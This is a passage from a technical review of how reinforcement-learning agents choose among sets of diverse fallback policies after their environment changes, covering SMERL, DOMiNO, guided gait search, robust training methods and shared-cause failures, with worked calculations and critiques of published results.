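These trials reduce the agent's return, because it has to run the bad policies too. If the HalfCheetah figures for a force of 300 are expected returns, one trial of each policy gives a total of −2,640, while five episodes with the policy that did best in training would give −2,121. The agent therefore loses about 520 by searching, but it finds a policy that returns 201 more per episode, so it makes up the loss after three more episodes. With ten trials per policy, it would need 26. If the environment changed again before the agent made up the loss, it would have done better not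 to search.

### How often chance picks the wrong policy

Returns vary from one episode to the next, so a worse policy can win the trials by luck. Suppose two policies have expected returns of 100 and 90 in the changed environment, and each episode adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 20. After n trials each, the difference between their averages has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 20√(2/n). The probability that the worse policy wins is

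Φ(−10 / (20√(2/n))),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. This gives 36 per cent after one trial each and 13 per cent after ten. Reducing it to 5 per cent takes 22 trials each.

Choosing the worse policy reduces the return by 10 per episode, so the average loss is 3.6 after one trial of each policy and 1.3 after ten. If the worse policy earned only 50, it would score higher in a single trial 4 per cent of the time, for an average loss of about 2. With this amount of noise, the average loss after one trial each is never more than 4.8, however much the two policies' average returns differ. A single trial of each is therefore often enough to rule out a policy that has stopped working, and telling two good policies apart may not be worth the extra episodes.

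This reasoning fails if disasters are rare. Suppose one policy earns 100 in 95 per cent of episodes and −1,000 in the rest, for an expected return of 45, while another always earns 90. If the agent tried each policy once, the first would earn more 95 per cent of the time. If it tried each ten times, the first would still earn more 60 per cent of the time.

The winning policy's trial score also tends to overstate its expected return. If five policies all have an expected return of 100 and the same noise as before, the highest of five single trials averages about 123. Both research teams avoided this bias by measuring the chosen policy in new episodes, five for SMERL and 40 for DOMiNO.

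### Guided search through thousands of gaits

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that trying every policy in turn is crude and suggest looking for a better method. Trying every policy becomes impractical when the set is large. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) gave a six-legged robot a repertoire of about 13,000 gaits. Each trial took roughly eight seconds, so testing every gait once would have taken about 30 hours.

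A quality-diversity search in simulation produced the repertoire, using the ground contact of each of the robot's six legs as the descriptor. The search took millions of trials, but a designer has to run it only once per type of robot.

When the robot senses a drop in performance, it starts a search called Intelligent Trial and Error. The simulated speeds serve as first predictions, and the robot repeats three steps:

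1. It picks a gait with a high predicted speed, a very uncertain prediction, or some of both.
2. It walks with that gait and measures its speed with an onboard depth camera.
3. It corrects the prediction for that gait, and adjusts the predictions for similar gaits in the same direction.

The third step uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar gaits have correlated errors. Ignoring measurement noise, the first trial changes the prediction for any other gait to

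old prediction + c · (measured speed − predicted speed),

where the speeds in brackets are those of the tested gait, and c is its correlation with the other gait. Suppose the robot expects 0.30 metres per second from a gait and measures 0.10. A similar gait with a prediction of 0.29 and c = 0.8 drops to 0.13. A very different gait with a prediction of 0.25 and c = 0.1 drops only to 0.23, so the robot would probably try that one next. A single failure can therefore rule out a whole family of gaits.

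The search stops when a measured speed exceeds 90 per cent of the highest predicted speed in the repertoire. For example, if the highest prediction is 0.24, any gait measured at more than 0.216 ends the search.

Cully and colleagues tested four kinds of damage: a leg shortened by half, a leg without power, a missing leg and two missing legs. The robot typically found a working gait after 8 trials and 66 seconds. Its median speed was between 0.17 and 0.24 metres per second, depending on the damage. A standard hand-designed gait reached 0.03 to 0.05 metres per second on the damaged robot. This comparison shows that the robot recovered, but not how much the search helped, because Cully and colleagues do not report how the repertoire's fastest gait would have performed on the damaged robot without a search.

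In another test, a robotic arm with eight joints had to drop a ball into a bin. In 14 conditions with stuck or misaligned joints, the arm usually succeeded in less than 30 seconds and fewer than ten trials.

The robot doesn't have to work out which part is broken. Cully and colleagues consider this an advantage over the usual approach, in which a robot diagnoses the fault and then follows a prepared plan. The diagnosis may be wrong, or there may be no plan for that fault. But the robot must still measure its own performance reliably. If the depth camera failed, the robot could miss the damage or choose a gait based on incorrect speed measurements.

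The trials also have to be harmless. In the tests in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, a bad gait wasted a few seconds, but a robot on a narrow ledge might fall during its first trial. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) describes a later method, Reset-free Trial and Error, which learns a model of how the damaged robot moves and uses it to plan each action. The robot can continue with its task while it learns, without returning to a starting point after each trial.

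### Choosing a policy at every step

HiP3, the method in *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), uses a bandit algorithm to choose among 100 policies that an agent has learned from stored data. The algorithm balances using policies that have given high rewards against trying those whose rewards are uncertain. The policies differ in how much they rely on the agent's model of the environment. Optimistic policies favor high predicted rewards, while pessimistic ones avoid situations where the predictions are uncertain. HiP3 sets no return margin.

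HiP3 first runs each policy once in the new environment and keeps the best five. An algorithm called LinUCB then chooses among the five at every step. In state s, written as a list of numbers, policy k gets the score

θₖ · s + ω √(sᵀ Aₖ⁻¹ s).

The first term predicts the immediate reward if policy k acts now, using weights θₖ fitted to the rewards that policy has received so far. The second term uses a matrix Aₖ, which records the states where policy k has acted, and is large if the policy has rarely acted in similar states. The policy with the highest score chooses the next action, and ω sets how strongly the algorithm favours less familiar policies.

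This lets the agent use different policies in different states. In tests on simulated robots with altered gravity, friction, noise and rewards, the agent used its most frequently chosen policy for only 42 per cent of the steps on average.

The immediate reward can be a poor guide to which fallback works. In the forest, every step on every route gives a reward of -1, even when the walker is stuck at the fallen tree, so LinUCB would find no difference between the routes. It could also switch halfway along one path to a policy trained to follow another. A bandit that chose one policy per episode, based on the whole return, would avoid both problems, but every choice would again require a full trial.

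HiP3 also needs trials. The first round takes up to 500 steps for each of the 100 policies, or 50,000 steps in total. These are on top of the 100,000 steps that the paper reports as the training budget in the new environment.

The paper also tests a version that picks the five candidates by predicting each policy's return from the stored data instead of running trials. On four altered tasks, the average final score was 78.4 with predictions and 82.1 with trials, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. The small difference is surprising because the stored data came from before the change and could not show which policies would suit the new environment. The initial choice may have mattered little because HiP3 continues to train the policies it uses, whereas fixed fallbacks would not improve.

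Performance can also fall before it improves. In 24 runs, half of them in altered environments, the agent took a median of 12,000 steps to return to its initial level, and the slowest run took 38,000. The paper suggests keeping the original policy as a fallback during this period.

### When a trial could end in a collision

In the junction experiment by Lecerf and colleagues, a car that selected its fallback by trial would test its optimal policy after the change and collide. Measuring the rate of rare accidents also takes many trials. After ten crossings without a collision, the collision rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent would take about 300 crossings without a collision.

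Before it acts, the car therefore has to detect that something has changed, and then either predict how each policy would perform or test the policies in simulation.

### Noticing the change

Kumar et al. and Zahavy et al. changed the environment before the trials began, so their agents never had to detect a change.

A drop in return is the simplest sign that the environment has changed, but it can take many episodes to detect. Suppose the return normally averages 100, with a standard deviation of 20 per episode. If the average falls to 0, a threshold of 50 detects the change after one episode in almost every case. If it falls to 90, the agent has to average 44 episodes to keep both false alarms and missed changes below 5 per cent. Slow detection matters less when the drop is small, because the agent loses little return per episode. But in driving, a collision may be the first event that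 lowers the return.

Lecerf and colleagues mention three kinds of warning that could come earlier. One network can predict the probability of a disaster, and another can estimate the range of possible returns instead of only the average. The third warning comes from training several networks on the same data and comparing their outputs. The outputs tend to differ on inputs unlike those in training, so a difference suggests an unfamiliar situation.

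None of these methods is certain to detect a change in dynamics. The walker's position at the fallen tree is familiar, so the networks would agree and predict a normal return. Comparing the predicted next position with the actual one would reveal the change, but only after the first blocked step.

False alarms can outnumber correct ones when changes are rare. Suppose a change affects 1 per cent of crossings, and a detector catches 95 per cent of these cases but also raises an alarm in 2 per cent of normal crossings. In 10,000 crossings, there would be 95 correct alarms and 198 false ones, so about two alarms in three would be false.

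Switching at every alarm can still be worthwhile. Suppose the slower turn reduces the reward by an extra 0.4, and after a change the optimal policy always causes a collision, which reduces it by 5. Switching is better on average if the probability of a change is above 0.4/5, or 8 per cent. After an alarm, this probability is about 32 per cent. The return margin also limits the average loss from a false alarm to at most ε if the fallback starts at the beginning of an episode.

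The agent also has to decide when to switch back. If it always avoids the blocked path, it will never find out that someone has removed the tree. The walker loses little by checking occasionally, but the car would risk a collision each time.

### Testing the policies in simulation

Lecerf and colleagues ended their first paper with a plan for a controller that would switch to a fallback based on what the car perceives. They built one in a follow-up paper for the same left turn. Oncoming drivers are either aggressive and ignore the turning car, or cooperative and slow down as it approaches. The car cannot observe which type a driver is. Both policies were trained only with aggressive drivers. Cooperative drivers can also cause a collision, because when they slow down, the gap in traffic no longer arrives when it did in training.

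At every step, the controller assigns possible types to the drivers, simulates the rest of the crossing under each policy, and repeats this M times. The estimated probability of a collision under policy π is

(1/M) Σ C(π, μᵢ),

where μᵢ is the i-th combination of driver types, and C is 1 if the simulated crossing ends in a collision and 0 otherwise. The policy with the lower estimate controls the car for the next step. The controller also compares each driver's observed speed with the speeds it would expect from the two types, and stops simulating a type that doesn't fit.

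Lecerf and colleagues tested the controller on 200 combinations of driver types. The scores in the table are averages over successful crossings only. "Hand-off training" means the fallback also practised taking over from the optimal policy.

| Controller | Crossings without a collision | Average score when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy alone | 49.6% | −1.200 |
| Fallback alone, no hand-off training | 88.5% | −1.500 |
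| Fallback alone, with hand-off training | 95.4% | −1.466 |
| Switching, no hand-off training | 89.0% | −1.380 |
| Switching, with hand-off training | 100% | −1.238 |

With hand-off training, switching was as safe as the fallback and nearly as fast as the optimal policy. But the scores are not fully comparable, because the optimal policy's average leaves out the half of its crossings in which it crashed.

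The perfect result also depends on the simulator. The controller considered the same two types of driver that appeared in the test, so one of the two was always correct. A driver who slowed down and then accelerated would match neither type. Lecerf and colleagues acknowledge that their predictions of other drivers are simple and that better ones would make the car safer.

Choosing the fallback in simulation requires someone to predict how drivers might behave, which was not necessary for training it. A designer who can simulate both types of driver could train a single policy on both, as in domain randomisation. Lecerf and colleagues did not include such a policy in the comparison.

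### Switching too late

Even the right fallback can fail if the agent chooses it too late. The simulated car can brake at up to 4 metres per second squared, so it needs v²/8 metres to stop from a speed of v. That is 50 metres at 20 metres per second and 72 metres at 24. A car 60 metres from the oncoming lane can therefore still stop from its initial speed of 20, but not if the optimal policy has already accelerated it to 24.

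A fallback may also do badly in states from which a safe crossing is still possible. In training, it normally starts each episode at the beginning of the approach and learns to slow down early, so it has little experience of high speeds close to the junction. This explains why switching without hand-off training was hardly safer than using the fallback alone, even though the controller could simulate both policies and choose between them.

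To train the fallback for the hand-off, Lecerf and colleagues started half of its episodes in states from the optimal policy's memory, using only states from before the car had crossed the junction. The fallback was worse at taking over when this share was smaller, and it had trouble learning when the share was larger because the starting states varied too much.

This training partly conflicts with the diversity reward. A fallback that starts where the optimal policy has been will initially drive at similar speeds, so it gets a larger similarity penalty. If the penalty is too strong, the fallback might brake or accelerate sharply to reduce it, when a small correction would be safer.

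The agent has to switch to the fallback before a collision becomes unavoidable. The planner in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* checks before each move that a safe trajectory will remain afterwards. A controller with a learned fallback could do something similar by simulating the optimal policy's next action, followed by the fallback for the rest of the crossing. If the simulation ended in a collision, the controller would switch immediately. At 60 metres from the junction, this check could stop the car from accelerating while it was still uncertain whether the car would need to brake.

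## How much the policy sets helped in tests with changed dynamics

The car at the junction had one fallback, but Kumar and colleagues gave each of three simulated robots five policies and tested them on a wider range of changes. The HalfCheetah robot had to reach a goal 3 units ahead. A two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper had to move forward, and received more reward for going faster, up to a target speed.

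In some tests, the researchers placed an obstacle up to 0.6 units high in the robot's way. In others, they applied a force to one joint for five steps early in the episode. They also cut the power to some motors for up to 100 steps. HalfCheetah lost four of its six motors, the walker two of six, and the hopper two of three.

They compared SMERL with several alternatives:

- one ordinary policy
- five ordinary policies in one latent-conditioned network
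- five policies trained for diversity alone
- five policies trained on a fixed sum of the task and diversity rewards
- one policy from adversarial training

Every agent with five policies chose one by trial. The results are averages over three training runs.

### SMERL against ordinary policies

On all nine combinations of robot and change, SMERL did at least as well as a single ordinary policy or a set of five. As the changes grew, the ordinary policies' performance dropped quickly and SMERL's more slowly. With the largest changes, every method failed on most of the tests.

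The fixed sum of rewards was usually no better than SMERL, but it did better on the walker with failed motors and somewhat better on the walker with obstacles. The policies trained for diversity alone solved the task only occasionally.

The published graphs make these differences look more certain than they are. Each shaded band extends half a standard deviation on either side of the average. With only three training runs, a 95 per cent confidence interval would extend about 2.5 standard deviations, five times as far.

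The choice of settings also favoured SMERL in one test, because Kumar and colleagues tuned it on the same HalfCheetah obstacle that they used in that test. They did not use the other eight combinations of robot and change for tuning. They tuned the fixed sum and the adversarial training on that obstacle too, so those comparisons are fairer than the ones with ordinary agents, which have no margin or diversity weight to tune. SMERL's results depended more on its settings in the obstacle tests than in the force tests.

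### One set of policies under a growing force

For one training run on each robot, Kumar and colleagues list the return of all five policies under several forces and obstacle heights. HalfCheetah's reward at each step is minus its distance to the goal, so it would earn −1,500 by staying at the start for all 500 steps. Running to the goal at a steady speed in 48 steps and staying there would earn about −72, which is what the best policy earned without a force.

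The table compares this policy with whichever of the five did best under each force. The last column gives the share of the lost return that the agent would recover by switching. For example, a force of 500 lowers the original policy's return by 597, and the best fallback earns 386 more than it, which is 65 per cent of the loss.

| Force | Best policy in training | Best policy under this force | Loss recovered |
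|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −72.3 | −72.3 | – |
| 100 | −83.8 | −83.8 | 0% |
| 300 | −424.1 | −222.7 | 57% |
| 500 | −669.5 | −283.7 | 65% |
| 700 | −913.9 | −769.7 | 17% |
| 900 | −1,282.5 | −1,238.3 | 4% |

Under a force of 500, the original policy was 1.34 units from the goal on average, and the best fallback was 0.57 units away. Under a force of 900, even the best policy averaged about 2.5 units from the goal, so switching policies no longer helped much. Since the force acts for only five of the 500 steps, most of the loss must come afterwards. Some gaits probably leave the robot upright after the push, while others leave it unable to recover.

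The fallback that helped most at 500 had the worst training return, −133.1, which was far more than 10 per cent below the best policy's. The policy that did best at 300 was also more than 10 per cent below, with a training return of −86.3.

Only one fallback was within the margin, with a training return of −77.0. Its return fell to −1,238.7 under a force of 300 and −1,196.3 under 500, so it did much worse than the policy it would have replaced. If a designer had discarded every policy outside the margin, the remaining fallback would not have helped the agent at either force.

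The −133.1 result may be partly due to bad luck, but the example is still better evidence for keeping several policies than for requiring them to be near-optimal.

### Where the fallbacks made no difference

HalfCheetah never needed a fallback in the obstacle tests, because the policy that was best in training also earned the highest return at every obstacle height. Its returns ranged from −74.3 to −68.0, compared with −72.3 without an obstacle, so the obstacles hardly affected it.

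Any advantage SMERL has in a test like this must come from a better main policy. Kumar and colleagues found that SMERL outperformed ordinary training even when the changes were small. A designer who saw only the average results could mistake this advantage for a benefit of switching policies.

The hopper gives the clearest example of a near-optimal fallback that works. Its best policy earned 663.9 in training but only 191.0 under a force of 90. Another policy earned 630.8 in training and 635.2 under the same force. Switching to this policy, whose training return was 5 per cent lower, could recover 94 per cent of the return that the best policy lost.

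The walker's fallbacks were much less useful when a force was applied. At a force of 70, the return of the policy that did best in training fell from 894.2 to 474.8, while the best fallback earned 513.9. At 90, the best fallback earned 122.2, more than three times the other policy's 34.6, but most of the original return was still lost.

The tables cover 30 changed conditions across the three robots. The policy that was best in training was still the best in 16 of them. A fallback did better in the other 14, and in nine of those the fallback had scored within 10 per cent of the best policy during training. Some of the gains are small enough to be due to chance, such as 557.4 against 535.9 for the hopper with an obstacle 0.4 high.

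### DOMiNO's ten policies

Zahavy and colleagues ran a larger experiment, with 20 training runs and ten policies in each set. They trained a simulated two-legged robot to walk or stand, then changed its body or its physics in four ways taken from an existing test suite. In a fifth test, they made two of its joints fail, with a new failure starting every 50 steps.

They chose DOMiNO's settings from results in the unaltered environment, so the changed environments had no influence on them.

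When the changes were small, DOMiNO did about as well as a single policy trained with the same algorithm. As the changes grew, the ratio of DOMiNO's return to the single policy's rose to between 1.5 and 2. This ratio can be high even when both agents do badly. For example, if a robot normally earns a return of 1,000 and a change reduces the single policy's return to 150, DOMiNO could earn twice as much and still fall 70 per cent short of the original. Zahavy and colleagues also plotted the returns themselves, which fell for every method as the changes grew, but more slowly for DOMiNO.

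The agent ran 100 trials to choose a policy, but most of the benefit came with fewer. When the researchers varied the total number of trials in a separate comparison, more trials helped, but the improvement soon levelled off. With about 30 trials in total, or three per policy, DOMiNO still did better than the single policy.

They also tested DOMiNO on BipedalWalker, another two-legged robot, which had trained only on flat ground. They changed the width and length of each leg segment by random amounts of up to 35 per cent, or added stumps, pits or stairs. They generated 30 random versions for each type and size of change.

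Performance fell gradually as the legs changed, and it fell less for DOMiNO than for the single policy. It dropped more abruptly when the terrain changed. The diverse policies helped with stumps and pits, though the loss was still large, and they made no clear difference on stairs. The gaits were all learned on flat ground, so the set may not include one that can climb.

### What produced the gain

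A policy set gives an agent several policies, differences between them, and the chance to try them before choosing one. The experiments with ordinary policies help separate these advantages, because an agent with five or ten ordinary policies can also try each one.

Zahavy and colleagues also trained ten policies on the task reward alone and let the agent choose among them in the same way. This agent did about as well as the agent with one policy. The researchers conclude that ordinary training had found the same policy ten times, so the agent gained nothing by choosing among them.

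In Kumar and colleagues' tests, five ordinary policies did better than one on every combination except HalfCheetah with obstacles, and SMERL did at least as well as the five. This suggests that some of SMERL's advantage over a single policy came from having several policies to try, and the rest from making those policies more different from each other.

The two studies had conflicting results on whether ordinary policies differ enough from one another to be useful. This may be because they used different learning algorithms and simulators, or because Kumar and colleagues had only three training runs. In both studies, though, deliberately diverse policies did better overall than the same number of ordinary ones.

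A designer could also train several ordinary agents separately, with different random seeds. In the football experiment by Fu and colleagues, four such agents found more passing routes than a SMERL set. The tests of SMERL and DOMiNO in changed environments did not include separately trained agents, so they do not show whether a diversity reward prepares a robot better than a few extra training runs.

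Different policies also help little if the agent cannot tell which one to choose. For HalfCheetah under a force of 300, choosing a policy at random would do worse on average than keeping the original policy.

The hopper under a force of 90 is an exception. Its five policies averaged 522 and the original policy earned 191, so a random choice would usually help. Trying each policy once would give a total return of 2,612, compared with 955 for five episodes with the original policy, so the agent would gain even while searching for a fallback.

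Searching through the policies can also reduce total reward when the original policy still works. Under a force of 50, the walker's original policy was the best of the five, with a reward of 787.6 per episode. Trying each policy once before returning to the original would give a total of 2,029 over the five trials, compared with 3,938 for five episodes with the original. The results for SMERL and DOMiNO leave out the trial episodes, so they overstate the reward an agent would get if the environment soon changed again.

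### Thousands of gaits under changed friction and mass

*AutoQD* tests much larger sets on BipedalWalker. The paper changes the friction of the ground or the mass of the robot by increasing amounts, and plots the return of the best policy in each method's set. It then measures the area under each curve, which is large if the best policy keeps a high return over a wide range of changes.

Aurora and LSTM-Aurora are quality-diversity methods that use a neural network to create their behaviour descriptors. DvD-ES is an evolutionary method that trains ten policies together for both return and diversity. The table also gives the effective number of policies, which counts near-duplicates as roughly one policy.

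| Method | Effective number of policies | Friction score | Mass score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic descriptors | 12.2 | 1,430 | 296 |
| Aurora | 2.9 | 1,309 | 261 |
| LSTM-Aurora | 3.4 | 1,226 | 272 |
| DvD-ES | 1.1 | 1,204 | 114 |
| SMERL | 5.5 | 496 | 71 |
| Hand-set descriptors | 1.6 | 30 | 13 |

The automatic descriptors scored highest for both changes, though only about 9 per cent above the next-best method. The friction and mass scores are on different scales, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

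DvD-ES could handle changed friction without a varied set of policies. Its ten policies were so similar that they counted as little more than one distinct policy, but its friction score was 84 per cent of the highest. For changed mass, its score was only 38 per cent of the highest. Apparently, one good gait was enough for many levels of friction, but alternatives helped more when the robot's mass changed.

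SMERL's policies were more varied than those of DvD-ES but did much worse when the dynamics changed. Part of the reason may be that their returns were already low before the change. *AutoQD* also reports a score that multiplies the effective number of policies by their average return, scaled so that the highest return of any method is 1. Dividing this score by the effective number gives an average return of about 0.38 for SMERL and 0.97 for DvD-ES. This suggests that many of SMERL's ten policies were far from optimal, so the test provides little evidence about sets whose policies all stay within a narrow margin of the optimal return.

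The paper also counts how many policies still worked after each change, meaning that their return was at least 90 per cent of the highest return any method had achieved before the change. By this standard, the set with automatic descriptors usually had the most working policies, whether friction or mass changed. At a threshold of 70 per cent, LSTM-Aurora had the most working policies when mass changed, and the set with automatic descriptors had the second most.

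Most of the automatically found policies did not adapt so well. Their average return after a change was generally lower than that of the other leading methods, but a few policies did exceptionally well. The agent therefore needs a good way to find those few.

The published scores do not count the episodes an agent would need to search its set for a suitable policy. Trying each policy once would take ten episodes with SMERL or DvD-ES, which had ten policies each, but thousands with the quality-diversity search if it produced thousands of policies, as it can. A guided search like the one Cully and colleagues used for their six-legged robot might remove much of this difference, but *AutoQD* did not combine its set with such a search.

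The choice of BipedalWalker also favoured the automatic descriptors. Before the dynamics changed, they led on that robot in the paper's three main scores, one for diversity alone and two that combine diversity with return. The paper does not test changed dynamics on HalfCheetah or the MuJoCo walker, where other methods led on some of these scores.

### Gravity outside the training range

Leon and colleagues tested DUPLEX on a simulated walker and a four-legged robot called Ant. They varied the gravity during training, then tested the robots in gravity at least 40 per cent stronger than the strongest training value or at least 40 per cent weaker than the weakest.

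In another test, the robots had to stay below a height limit 20 per cent lower than any in training. This changes the task, so it does not count as an environment shift.

DUPLEX got more reward than UVFA, a method that uses one network for many tasks but has no diversity reward. DUPLEX's policies also covered a wider range of behaviours. The results are averages over five training runs. DOMiNO was not part of this comparison because it had failed in training.

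These tests have limited relevance to fallback policies. The agent trained under many levels of gravity, much as in domain randomisation, and received the current gravity as an input, so it could adjust a policy to the new gravity without switching to another one. In the SMERL and DOMiNO tests, the agent had trained in only one environment and did not know what had changed.

The advantage over UVFA could also come from the entropy term that stabilises DUPLEX's predictions, rather than from diversity. Testing DUPLEX in the same unfamiliar gravity with only the diversity reward removed would show how much the diverse policies contributed.

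### SMERL against adversarial training

Kumar and colleagues used adversarial training for comparison, with a second learner pushing the robot's torso and feet to make the task harder. The robot's agent needed five times as many training steps as the others to match an ordinary agent's performance in the original environment.

Adversarial training produced a policy that handled forces and failed motors better than an ordinary policy did, but handled obstacles worse. The force tests were similar to what it had practised in training. Kumar and colleagues found that SMERL was more consistently robust across all the tests.

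A robust policy works well when similar behaviour can succeed before and after the change. For example, a robot can often walk on a slightly more slippery floor by adjusting its usual gait. But training it to handle mud and wind would not help much if a fallen tree blocked the shortest path and the robot still tried to take it. A set of policies should have its greatest advantage over a single robust policy when the robot needs an entirely different behaviour, such as taking another route.

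### What newer robust training can do

Robust training has improved since the SMERL experiments. Kim and Sreenath train a policy on a collection of simulators with different physical properties, and give more weight to those in which it does badly. If simulator k has an original weight ρₖ and the policy's estimated value there is hₖ, the new weight is proportional to

ρₖ e^(−βhₖ),

where β determines how strongly training concentrates on the difficult simulators. Suppose two simulators start with equal weights, and the policy's estimated values are 100 in one and 90 in the other. With β = 0.1, their new weights are about 0.27 and 0.73. A limit on how far the weights may move keeps training from concentrating entirely on the worst simulator.

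A second network makes training more cautious within each simulator. The method judges an action by the values of the states that might follow, giving the bad ones more weight than a plain average would. Kim and Sreenath call the combined method robust adversarial policy optimization (RAPO).

RAPO was tested on a simulated walker, with five training runs. The robot's mass, inertia, friction and motor strength were scaled in separate tests from 0.5 to 1.5 times normal, with 0.8 to 1.2 treated as the familiar range. Within that range, RAPO did about as well as ordinary training. Outside it, the return from ordinary training collapsed, domain randomisation slowed the decline without preventing it, and RAPO's return dropped only modestly and stayed high. Removing either part of the method made it less robust.

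In a harder test, a simulated quadrotor had to move a load hanging from a flexible cable along a set path. The familiar loads weighed up to 0.25 kilograms and hung from cables of up to 0.5 metres. In the changed environment, the load weighed 0.5 kilograms and hung from a 1-metre cable, and random disturbances could be twice as strong. The table gives the error in the load's position. EPOpt, another robust method, trains mainly on the episodes that go worst.

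| Training | Error with familiar loads (cm) | Error after the change (cm) | Crashes after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.5 | 18.2 | 40% |
| Domain randomisation | 7.8 | 14.6 | 12% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 | 13.9 | 16% |
| Adversarial | 8.4 | 15.2 | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 | 9.4 | 0% |

The position errors leave out episodes that ended in a crash, which makes the methods that crashed often look better than they were. The crash rates are also uncertain. Kim and Sreenath base them on 20 episodes, but a 12 per cent crash rate would then mean 2.4 crashes, so either the number of episodes or some of the percentages must be wrong. If RAPO did complete 20 episodes without a crash, its true crash rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

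Even with that uncertainty, these results make SMERL's success against adversarial training less impressive. The adversarial method in the table is the same one that SMERL was compared with in 2020, and RAPO had a much smaller error than it did after the change. But SMERL and RAPO were never tested in the same environment. Their margins over the adversarial method can't be used to rank them, because the robots, the changes and the measures of success differed.

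RAPO also needs simulators whose physical properties the designer can vary, while SMERL needs trials after the change. The better choice may depend on whether varying the simulator is easier than letting the robot experiment.

### Whether both sides had equal trials

A fair comparison should give both sides the same chance to learn about the changed environment. The table shows how many policies each side could choose from after the change.

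| Comparison | Policies in the diverse set | Policies on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| SMERL and ordinary training | 5 | 1 or 5 |
| SMERL and adversarial training | 5 | 1 |
| DOMiNO and ordinary training | 10 | 1 or 10 |
| Automatic descriptors and SMERL | Thousands | 10 |

The diverse sets performed better than sets of five or ten ordinary policies given the same number of trials. No comparison let a robust training method try several policies and choose the best. SMERL uses five episodes to find its best policy, but an agent with one adversarially trained policy has no others to try, so those episodes would not help it.

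That comparison would be fairer if the agent could try each of five adversarial policies trained separately. Each might withstand pushes in a slightly different way, and one might also get past an obstacle. Alternatively, a single robust policy could be trained further on the five episodes, though so few would probably not improve it much.

A designer could combine the two approaches by using a robust policy as the main one and keeping diverse fallbacks for changes it cannot handle. The agent would then search less often, because the main policy would still work after many ordinary changes in friction or mass. Researchers could test whether the fallbacks were worth adding by comparing this agent with the robust policy alone, counting the return from every trial episode.

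## Changes and faults that affect every policy in the set

A policy set is useless if one cause stops all of its policies. Suppose an agent has five policies, and each has a 30 per cent chance of failing after a change. If the failures are independent, all five fail together with a probability of 0.3⁵, or 0.24 per cent. Now suppose that a broken camera, which has a 10 per cent chance of occurring, stops every policy. If each policy still fails 30 per cent of the time overall, it must fail 22.2 per cent of the time when the camera works. The probability that all five fail is then

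0.1 + 0.9 × 0.222⁵ ≈ 10.05 per cent,

or about 41 times as high. Five more policies would reduce it only to 10.00 per cent. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

The five policies are still much better than one, since they reduce the failure rate from 30 to 10.05 per cent. If their failures were independent, the rate would fall to 0.24 per cent, so the policies achieve 67 per cent of the gain expected from independence. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) uses a similar measure for groups of programs that vote on the answer.

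Shared causes matter most when failures are rare. If two policies each fail with probability p, and their failures have a correlation of ρ, both fail with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two policies each fail with probability p = 0.3 and their failures have correlation ρ = 0.6, both fail in 21.6 per cent of cases, 2.4 times the rate for independent failures. With p = 0.01 and the same correlation, both fail in about 0.6 per cent of cases, about 60 times the independent rate.

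Separate training does not make failures independent. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) measured the correlation between the errors of pairs of image-recognition networks. For handwritten letters, it was 0.71 when both networks had the same training images, design and method of setting their initial weights, and 0.58 when all three differed. Most of the reduction came from using different images. Each network misread about 10 per cent of the letters, so at a correlation of 0.58 both would misread the same letter about 6.5 per cent of the time, compared with 1.1 per cent if their errors were independent. The exact numbers may not apply to policies, which choose actions instead of naming images.

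Software engineers have had the same problem with separately written programs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that programmers with similar training tend to misread a specification in the same way. Policies trained in the same simulator could likewise share its errors. If the simulated floor has too much grip, every gait may slip on the real one.

### When the sensor fault follows every route

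A degraded sensor affects every policy that relies on it. Policies that visit different states help only if the fault is limited to some of those states. Suppose the walker in the forest finds its position by satellite. If dense trees block the signal along route A, the walker can take route B through open ground. But if the receiver reports every position 5 metres too far north, a walker heading north on either route will turn 5 metres too early and walk into the undergrowth.

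There is little direct evidence on how well fallbacks handle faults that affect every policy in the set. SMERL's theory excludes such faults, and the tests of SMERL and DOMiNO changed the environment's dynamics instead. In a left-turn driving task, Lecerf and colleagues enlarged a car's collision radius but kept the observed positions accurate. Most of the relevant experiments tested policies one at a time.

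*What Does a Skill Vocabulary Cost?* (2026) reports that the average success rates of three differently designed policies for a simulated robot arm fell when the camera view, lighting, textures, image noise, layout or starting position changed. The rates fell from 85.8 to 36.6 per cent, from 67.7 to 29.5 per cent and from 81.0 to 33.7 per cent. These averages do not show whether the policies failed in the same cases, but even if their failures were independent, all three would fail in about 30 per cent of cases.

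A single change can make a policy fail almost completely. The benchmark *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) tested 14 robot policies. One of them, X-VLA, succeeded in 68.2 per cent of 1,000 cases with the original camera view, but in 1.3 per cent when it started with a different view. X-VLA's success fell most when the view changed, while two other policies were hurt most by sensor noise and the remaining 11 by movement of the target. Policies from different developers may therefore have different weaknesses, which could make them useful fallbacks for one another even if they normally move in similar ways.

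### Policies that use different sensors

SMERL's policies behave differently but receive the same observations. In *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift*, Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues (2026) instead trained several networks to imitate the same expert, but hid a random selection of the robot's readings from each one. If each of five networks has a 50 per cent chance of receiving a given reading, the probability that all five receive it is about 3 per cent. A fault in one reading should therefore usually leave at least one network unaffected.

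The robot blends the actions of its networks instead of choosing one network, giving more weight to those with lower estimated uncertainty. When Lemmel and colleagues added an error of 0.1 to one joint angle of Ant, the simulated four-legged robot, it could no longer walk, even if its networks received different readings. The researchers then let the networks keep learning during use, with the blended action as their target. Over 100 episodes, the robot almost fully recovered if each network received 50 or 70 per cent of the readings, but not if every network received all of them. When a different joint reading was stuck at zero, the robot recovered only partially.

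Different inputs were not enough without further learning, perhaps because blending lets a confused network interfere with an unaffected one. Suppose the unaffected network wants to move a joint by 0.2 and the confused one by −0.8. If the confused network reports four times the variance, it gets a weight of 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. The blended movement is

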